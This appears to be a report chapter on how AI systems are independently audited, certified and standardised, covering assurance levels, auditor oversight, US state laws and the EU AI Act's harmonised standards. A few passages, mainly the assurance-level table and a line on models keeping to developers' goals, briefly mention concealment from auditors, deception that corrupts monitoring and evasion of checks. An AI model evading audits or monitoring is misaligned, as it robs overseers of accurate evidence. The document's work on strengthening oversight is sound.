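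The forum's eight founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio. None of them is a frontier developer, and the terms bind a developer only if it accepts them in a contract. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release, so outsiders can at least compare its terms with the forum's. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible.

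### Four levels of assurance

Even with standard terms, "audited" could mean anything from a short test to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from which a reader can tell how much the auditor examined and what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
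| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, mostly black-box, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision in the company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
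| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own rules for releasing the system. The lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but an auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest level.

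The levels describe how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is unfavourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. A hospital that sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement can tell that the audit was rigorous, but it has to read the findings to learn whether the safeguards are good.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

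In the cost model, each relying party that accepts a certificate saves $48,000. A $450,000 AAL-1 audit would therefore pay for itself with 10 relying parties, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit with 21. A widely used model has far more business customers than that. But the comparison favors separate checks, because no hospital could carry out an AAL-2 audit for $50,000 or persuade the developer to allow one. Much of the benefit of a shared audit would come from examining things that no customer examines today.

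Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might gain from greater demand for audits. The cost estimates and the claim that AAL-1 is already achievable therefore deserve checking by someone who doesn't sell audits, though this potential conflict of interest doesn't make the levels wrong.

### From the contract to the report

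The proposed audit follows a standard sequence of scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. The contract defines the auditor's task. Before testing, the auditor can write down the questions, measurements and pass criteria so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records any objections the developer has. If they still disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration without delaying the rest of the audit.

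Scoping deserves the most care, because an auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. It may also secure its public service but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where someone could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

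The report then has to contain:

- the scope, with anything the auditor left out and why
- the assurance level
- the conclusions and any reservations
- the reasoning behind each conclusion
- recommendations for fixing problems
- as much documentation as confidentiality allows.

The company's board gets the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The hospital would see a standardised public summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The arrangement Charnock and colleagues propose gives relying parties more information, because a fair summary can still omit details that matter to a particular reader.

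Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. At a discussion reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, participants thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible the templates should be, given how much evaluations vary.

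A template can't define what counts as safe enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Two auditors could follow the same steps and fill in the same headings but still disagree about whether the same company passes. Schiff found a similar gap in ISO/IEC reports that describe tests without setting thresholds.

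One report can't cover every use of a system either. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated version, purpose, setting and group of users. The hospital would learn little about the triage assistant from an audit of the underlying model, and an audit of the assistant with adult patients wouldn't automatically apply to a children's ward. They also point out that a single model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that an independent check may be needed only for the screening. Hospitals can share the audit of the model and perhaps most of the audit of the assistant, but each still has to check the assistant on its own ward.

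### Who checks the auditor

In the used-car example, the market collapsed if the tester passed more than a quarter of the cars that should have failed. A hospital sees only an AI auditor's finished report, so it cannot measure the auditor's error rate and needs someone to inspect the auditor's work.

In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helped run workshops on how other industries had developed standards. It later recommended a study of how to choose accreditation bodies, so that certifiers would apply AI standards consistently. Brundage and colleagues go further by proposing an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their qualified staff and internal quality controls.

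Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It would inspect audits, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them.

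Two decades after its creation, the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022. Oversight hasn't made financial audits reliable, but without inspections nobody would have known about these deficiencies. An AI overseer could publish a similar figure, along with how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. If agreement were low, relying parties would know that the choice of auditor was affecting the result.

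High entry requirements could also leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that access to models, legal protection and institutional standing are unevenly distributed among evaluators, and that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. An accreditation programme built around today's best-known evaluators could make that imbalance permanent.

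Auditors may also refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued, because their fees are small compared with the damage such systems could do. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who follow good practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The hospital would also have less reason to believe a report if the auditor faced no consequences for carelessness.

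### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, already come with accreditation and international recognition. The standard requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover.

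An outside certifier first reviews whether the organisation is ready and then examines how its management system works in practice. It returns at least once a year and carries out a fuller review every three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers, including what auditors must know and how to calculate the length of an audit. The general standard already prohibits certifiers from approving a management system they recently helped design. A national accreditation body can check the certifier against these requirements, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another so that customers abroad can rely on their decisions.

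The certificate shows a hospital that the vendor had a working system for managing AI, within the stated scope, when the certifier visited. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so the certificate doesn't show how many emergencies the triage assistant misses. It might not cover the team that builds the assistant, so the hospital should read the scope first.

### One certificate, many countries

Computer security is a long-running test of whether countries will accept one another's technical evaluations. In the early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries had separate criteria for judging the security of computer products. They combined these into the Common Criteria, which later became ISO/IEC 15408. In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise certificates from one another's national schemes, and other countries joined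 later.

A manufacturer first describes what its product protects and against which threats, often using a profile written for that type of product. It then pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A national body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. The original arrangement covered levels up to EAL4, and each government could insist on its own evaluation for anything higher.

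The savings could be large, because evaluations were expensive. In the 1990s, some manufacturers reported spending $1 million or even $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. If five governments had each required a $1 million evaluation, the manufacturer would have saved $4 million by having the other four accept the first.

But buyers could easily misread the certificates. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. The profile behind it assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and required protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. A buyer who saw "EAL4" and connected the computer to the internet was relying on a claim the laboratory had never checked. Like the proposed AI levels, EAL4 described how deeply the laboratory had evaluated the product, while the strength of the security depended on which claims it had evaluated.

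In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson attacked two certified models of card payment terminal used in shops across Britain. They showed that someone with basic technical skills could tap the connection between card and terminal and obtain the card details and PIN. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but the designers had combined them badly. The researchers blamed both the terminals and the certification process, including the incentives that process created.

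In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson traced security certification in banking to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense by a task force led by Willis Ware. They argued that the report had identified many of the right problems, but that certification now operated in very different circumstances. A defence ministry that evaluates a computer for its own use suffers if the evaluation is poor. When a manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, the loss may fall on a bank or its customers, and a laboratory known for leniency may attract more business.

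Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' certificates, so a manufacturer can look for the most lenient laboratory in any of them. Countries that issue Common Criteria certificates review one another's schemes to guard against this. In 2014 they also reduced general recognition to Evaluation Assurance Level 2 (EAL2) and accepted higher levels only for certain evaluations against jointly developed profiles. Governments were more willing to rely on a foreign laboratory when they had agreed in detail on what it should test.

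The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives its members common methods but does not yet require them to accept one another's results. Politics may also prevent an audit from starting. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. They note that Chinese data rules and US export controls could each keep foreign auditors from examining AI systems.

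### When the company pays its own auditor

The Common Criteria's critics had good reason to worry about laboratories that depend on the companies they evaluate. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the others under the usual rules. Under the new arrangement, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their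 readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. If all of the reported 7% really were over the limit, the auditors had passed 88% of the factories that exceeded it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a more extreme version of what happened at the boundaries between grades of Chicago wheat.

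Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people can't fully explain the difference. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

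Frontier developers also choose their evaluators, and often pay them. That doesn't mean AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. Some have research reputations to protect, and some take no money from developers. But even those that charge nothing may fear losing access to the next model. AEF-1's ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't remove that fear, or the hope of being hired again.

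The Gujarat reforms would be hard to copy in full. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, and AI has few. Repeating a three-week investigation would also cost an overseer more than measuring a chimney again, especially if the developer has since changed the model. The overseer could still rerun a random sample of the automated tests, so good logs and fixed test methods are useful for policing auditors as well as for comparing models.

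Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources of payment, including insurers, business customers, industry levies and a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. At AAL-3, however, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Insurers have a strong interest in estimating the losses they cover, but less interest in harms their policies exclude. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start by convening the founding members and providing the first money. Assessors would no longer depend on one developer for payment, but they would still depend on the industry unless someone outside it controlled how the fund was spent.

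### Laws that require or encourage audits

Several US states have begun to create a market for independent checks. Their laws differ in whether a developer must hire an auditor and in how much they specify about the audit.

| Law | What it does | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 | How to compare companies that wrote different safety frameworks |
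| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate independent verification organisations | Who will hire them, since no developer has to |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | How a buyer can tell a good registered auditor from a poor one |

Illinois creates the most certain demand for audits. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for an annual audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The same section requires a developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can check whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. But since each developer writes its own framework, one that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. A hospital that compared only the audit results might then choose the wrong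 developer.

Kalkar and colleagues report that under California's SB 813, an auditing organisation can earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. This could give relying parties something like accreditation, although a documented method isn't necessarily a good one. Because no one is legally required to use these organisations, demand will have to come from customers, insurers or developers that want to stand out.

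Connecticut has started a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations, which will assess systems against risk standards set by the state. Virginia is studying whether such organisations would be useful. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these laws and bills acknowledge the lack of standards for AI systems and their assessors, and rely on existing guidance instead.

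If every state set its own criteria, developers would pay for overlapping audits, as they did in the cost model when relying parties split between two standards. States could avoid much of this waste by accepting one another's approved auditors, but the Common Criteria suggest they would first have to agree on what auditors should check.

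## European standards and the presumption of conformity

The European Union has a similar problem to the American states, because each of its 27 members could decide what makes an AI system acceptable. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives them all the same requirements and relies on technical standards for much of the detail. If a company follows the right standard, authorities in every member country must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which no private certificate can make them do.

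The EU has regulated goods such as toys and lifts this way for decades. There are about 27,000 European standards, according to the Romanian news report *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* (Gândul). About 3,650 of them are harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the EU's request to supply the technical detail for a law.

### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The essential requirements for these systems, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

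The requirements are broad. Article 15 demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so it's a standard in the lawyer's sense. The EU fills in the detail in five steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular subjects. For AI, it sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, and listed ten subjects.
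2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a review of substance.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

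A standard doesn't change anyone's legal position until it is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity.

Suppose a cited standard specified a method for counting the emergencies a triage assistant misses, and set a limit. A vendor that met the limit could rely on the same test results in Lisbon and Warsaw. An authority that doubted the system could still investigate, but it would need evidence that something was wrong. A vendor could instead use its own method, but it would have to show that the method satisfied the Act.

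In the cost model, a certificate saved money only if enough relying parties chose to accept it. The presumption assures a provider that the authorities will accept its conformity with a harmonised standard, but not that buyers will. A hospital can still refuse an assistant that conforms to every harmonised standard. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard doesn't help a provider show that its training data were suitable.

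### When a provider can assess itself

For some systems, applying a standard can remove the need for an outside check. Article 43 determines who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. One of its rules covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. A provider that has applied the harmonised standards in full can either assess the system itself or pay a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. The provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the standards or if the standards don't exist.

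| High-risk system | Provider applies all the relevant cited standards | Provider doesn't, or none exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric systems | Self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Other uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in products whose own law allows self-assessment for those who follow standards, such as toys | Self-assessment remains possible | Notified body |

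The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, changed the rule for products but not the one for biometrics. A toy maker, for example, can normally assess its own toys if it follows the harmonised toy standards. If a toy contains high-risk AI, the maker can now assess it only if it also applies standards that cover all of the Act's essential requirements.

The hospital's triage assistant would probably still need assessment by a notified body. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses for which self-assessment is enough, but software that guides treatment is usually also a medical device. Under the amended Article 43, a system in both categories follows the assessment procedure for the product. EU medical-device law requires an outside assessor for most software of this kind even if the vendor follows standards, so standards could shorten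 the assessor's work but not replace it.

The shared audits described earlier saved money because many parties relied on a single independent check. The biometric rule saves money by not requiring an independent check before the system goes on sale. That may be reasonable if the standard is so precise that the provider and an outsider would reach the same verdict. If the standard leaves room for judgement, the provider can judge in its own favour. The factories in Gujarat are an example of what can happen when the party being checked has too much influence over the result. Authorities can inspect the system later, but by then people are already using it.

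### What the Commission expected checks to cost

The official estimates of these costs are forecasts from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the proposed Act. For an example high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, the Commission expected the requirements to add about €6,000 to €7,000 by 2025, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the system needed it. The Commission estimated the total cost of compliance across the economy at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

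A supporting study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated higher costs for companies starting from nothing. Such a company could spend €29,277, about 17% of the development cost, to meet the requirements for the same system. A company without a quality management system (the procedures it uses to control its own work) might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

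Later in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study's figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It warned that a small company with one high-risk system could have to pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS replied that the costs applied only to high-risk systems, and that the highest figures applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

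This dispute is partly about how many systems a company sells. A €193,000 quality system costs more than the example AI system itself, but spread over 20 such AI systems, it costs less than €10,000 for each. The 2026 amendments let most small and medium-sized companies meet some of the quality-system requirements in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest companies.

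The forecasts are a poor guide to the cost of checking a sophisticated medical assistant. Cohen's estimate of at least $300,000 to vet one complex hospital algorithm is more than the development cost of the system in the Commission's example. The forecasts were also based on the assumption that companies would be complying by 2025, but the high-risk duties still haven't begun.

### The first harmonised standard

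EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete all five steps. Its public consultation began on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The process took almost three years and five months from the Commission's request.

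CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any industry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as designed to cover Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.

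According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that implements EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption doesn't cover Articles 9 to 15. Conforming to the standard therefore can't show that a triage assistant is accurate enough. Neither can an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and audits of quality systems have missed faulty products before.

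The standard doesn't let providers assess their own biometric systems either, because that depends on standards for the essential requirements. For now, it mainly saves providers some of the work of designing a quality system and arguing that it satisfies the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a company prepare, but it gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission hasn't cited that standard.

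The law also leaves unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. The main sentence of Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the essential requirements, and Article 17 is in the next part of the Act, among the obligations of providers. The 2026 amendments left that sentence unchanged, but they tell the Commission to request further standards that would give a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in both parts, which suggests that lawmakers thought Article 40 already covered both.

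### The standards that are still missing

The drafts that matter most for the essential requirements are still waiting for citation. The letters "pr" mark a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Part of the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Article 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 |
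| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but these counts overstate how close the committee is to finishing. The published documents include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which fills a gap in the table.

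The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. Smith blames the complexity of the subject, a tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for a large and varied group of people to agree. Some of the delay was predictable, since ISO/IEC estimates that a new standard takes about three years and the Commission had allowed less than two.

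In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim is to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group can usually write faster than a large committee, but people outside it have less say in the wording.

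Companies have to design products before the standards are final. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act, and pays particular attention to how start-ups and smaller companies were dealing with the planned standards.

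### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave the lack of standards as one reason, along with missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen described it as a way to get standards and guidelines ready first. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules."

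The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states made those dates the fixed start dates instead. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards could still be late. If they are, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system would need a notified body, even if it was willing to follow a standard.

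Postponing the first date by 16 months also gives providers that much longer to sell high-risk systems that may never have to meet the requirements. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Under Article 41, which the amendments left unchanged, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable time. A common specification gives the same presumption as a harmonised standard and also allows self-assessment under Article 43. Providers that don't follow it have to justify their own solution as at least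 equivalent.

The Commission would then need the technical knowledge it normally gets from the standards bodies. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards aren't ready by the 2027 deadline. Guidelines could help a provider understand the law, but wouldn't give it a presumption of conformity or let it avoid a notified body.

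The amendments are also meant to keep companies from paying twice for similar checks. The Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Makers of AI-enabled machinery will be able to use AI Act standards to show that they meet the AI requirements in machinery law until machinery has its own standards. These changes come closer than any others in the amending law to the saving in the cost model, because they let a provider reuse evidence it already has.

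### Who should decide what is acceptable

Faster drafting wouldn't satisfy critics who think standards committees shouldn't make some of these decisions. A committee writing a standard on bias may have to decide how much more often a hiring system can wrongly reject women than men, whereas the strength of a lift cable is an engineering question, even if setting it also means deciding how much safety is worth paying for. People who miss out on a job because of the committee's choice never elected it. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making.

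According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members in its sample represented companies or consultancies, while 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society. These figures cover participation in drafting and don't measure how much each group influenced the drafts. Company experts also don't control the final vote, because national standards bodies vote on European standards. Still, the people who write a draft have a lot of influence over what those bodies vote on.

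CEN and CENELEC present their process as inclusive. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) features ANEC, a consumer representative that contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of national equality bodies. These organisations can comment on drafts but cannot block a standard. The Commission's review provides a further check. The Commission can replace a standard that neglects fundamental rights, which would let a public authority overrule the committee.

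Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the committee does. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who is working on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). Before that complaint, the European Commission had defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which called transparency a key principle for the standards bodies and pointed to a code of conduct that every participant must follow. But a patients' group can't learn from a code of conduct who proposed a particular limit, or why.

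Even the finished text costs money. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a paid download. The EU's Court of Justice considered this kind of restriction in March 2024, in a case brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Commission had refused, because of copyright, to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court decided that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to release the four requested. It didn't abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to put them all online for free.

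In October 2026 the Commission proposed doing roughly that for the 3,650 or so harmonised standards. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene* reports that the proposal would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve small companies, academics and civil society, and would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission expects the whole reform to save companies about €300 million a year in compliance costs. Parliament and the member states still have to approve it. Somebody will also have to replace the income from sales, which is the difficulty Swann saw with free standards.

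The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has meanwhile pressed the Commission on its own part in the process. After the Commission replied in detail on 12 February 2026, she wrote that it had clarified how it monitors the work and what its officials do in JTC 21, but that important issues remained, particularly over transparency. On 27 November she asked it to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests aren't binding. If the Commission complies soon, outsiders could still follow the last stages of the drafts on bias and risk management, where the committee's choices affect people's rights most directly.

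## Which properties can be written into a standard

The European committee drafting standards on cybersecurity, robustness and bias will find some of these subjects much easier to standardize than others. It can expect auditors across Europe to agree on whether a company logs every access to its model, but not on whether a hiring system is fair. The level of agreement affects how much a standard can save. In the market with 10 developers and 40 relying parties, a standard had to replace at least 34% of each separate check to be worth writing.

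A property is codifiable if someone can write it down so that competent strangers who apply the text reach the same verdict, and the right one. Four things have to be true:

- People agree on a definition of the property.
- Outsiders can observe an indicator of it, such as a measurement or a record.
- The authors can list in advance the conditions in which people will use the system.
- The indicator stays linked to the property even when developers are trying to pass.

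That last condition can stop holding once developers or models adapt to a test, but many properties fail one of the other conditions long before then.

The weight of a bushel of wheat was easy to write into a standard. Chicago's merchants knew what they meant by it, any inspector with a scale could measure it, and it didn't depend on who bought the wheat. Whether a triage assistant recognises a textbook stroke is almost as easy to standardise. Physicians agree on the right answer, anyone with access can send the assistant test cases, and a committee can list the languages and age groups it has to serve. Whether the assistant reassures worried parents appropriately is harder to standardise, because people would disagree about what "appropriately" means before they could choose a test.

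### Why some properties resist

An experienced triage nurse may see that a patient is seriously ill before she can say how she knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, quotes his starting point, "we can know more than we can tell", and his example of a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say what they recognised. A committee can't write the nurse's knowledge into a standard unless someone can put it into words.

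Sometimes the experts can state their requirements clearly, but those requirements differ. An emergency department and an insurer that worry about opposite errors could each define a safe assistant, and the two definitions would conflict.

The right answer may also depend on circumstances that a standard's writers can't list in full. "See a doctor tomorrow" may be good advice in a city but dangerous on an island where the doctor comes only on Thursdays. A committee can add a rule for islands, but it will not think of every such case.

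Some properties have no experts a committee could consult. For example, nobody yet knows what measurement would show whether a model will keep to its developer's goals in a situation unlike any that people have tested. A committee could still write a definition and a test, and laboratories might get consistent results, but no one could say whether they were right.

Better drafting helps with only some of these problems, so it is useful for a committee to know which ones it has. One way to find out is to give the same 100 cases to several experts working separately, and then to competent outsiders who have only a draft of the standard.

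| What happens | Likely reason |
| --- | --- |
| The experts agree, but strangers using the draft reach other verdicts | The draft leaves out something the experts know |
| The experts accept the same facts and still reach different verdicts | They disagree about what the property is |
| The experts disagree until they learn who will use the system, and where | The answer depends on context |
| The experts' verdicts don't predict how systems later behave | Nobody understands the property yet |

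The Sydney group's rerun of the triage study looks like a case of experts accepting the same facts but disagreeing about the right advice. With one physician and 15 answers, this is only a hint, and a committee would want many more physicians and answers.

### Unwritten or unwritable

When the experts agree and the strangers don't, the knowledge the strangers lack may be impossible to write down, or perhaps nobody has tried. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argued that economists used "tacit" far too loosely, for almost anything people hadn't written down.

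Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, follows in detail the argument of researchers who divided knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what they can't articulate at all. They set the last kind aside as not very interesting and concentrated on the middle one, which can look tacit to an outsider. For example, a group of scientists may know their field's written rules so well that they never look them up, so a visitor who sees no rulebook concludes that they work by intuition.

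In other cases there really is no rulebook, because people who agree on what they are doing have little reason to write one until a dispute arises. An authority that both sides accept can then settle the dispute and record the answer. Cowan and colleagues suggested that without such an authority, people often turn to a guru. A hospital that believes a test result because the evaluator is famous is doing roughly the same.

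In this view, whether people write down knowledge they could articulate depends on the costs and benefits. The Chicago wheat trade fits this well. Once grain elevators made written grades worthwhile, the Board of Trade wrote grades that captured a good part of the skill of judging wheat by eye, which must have seemed a matter of experience.

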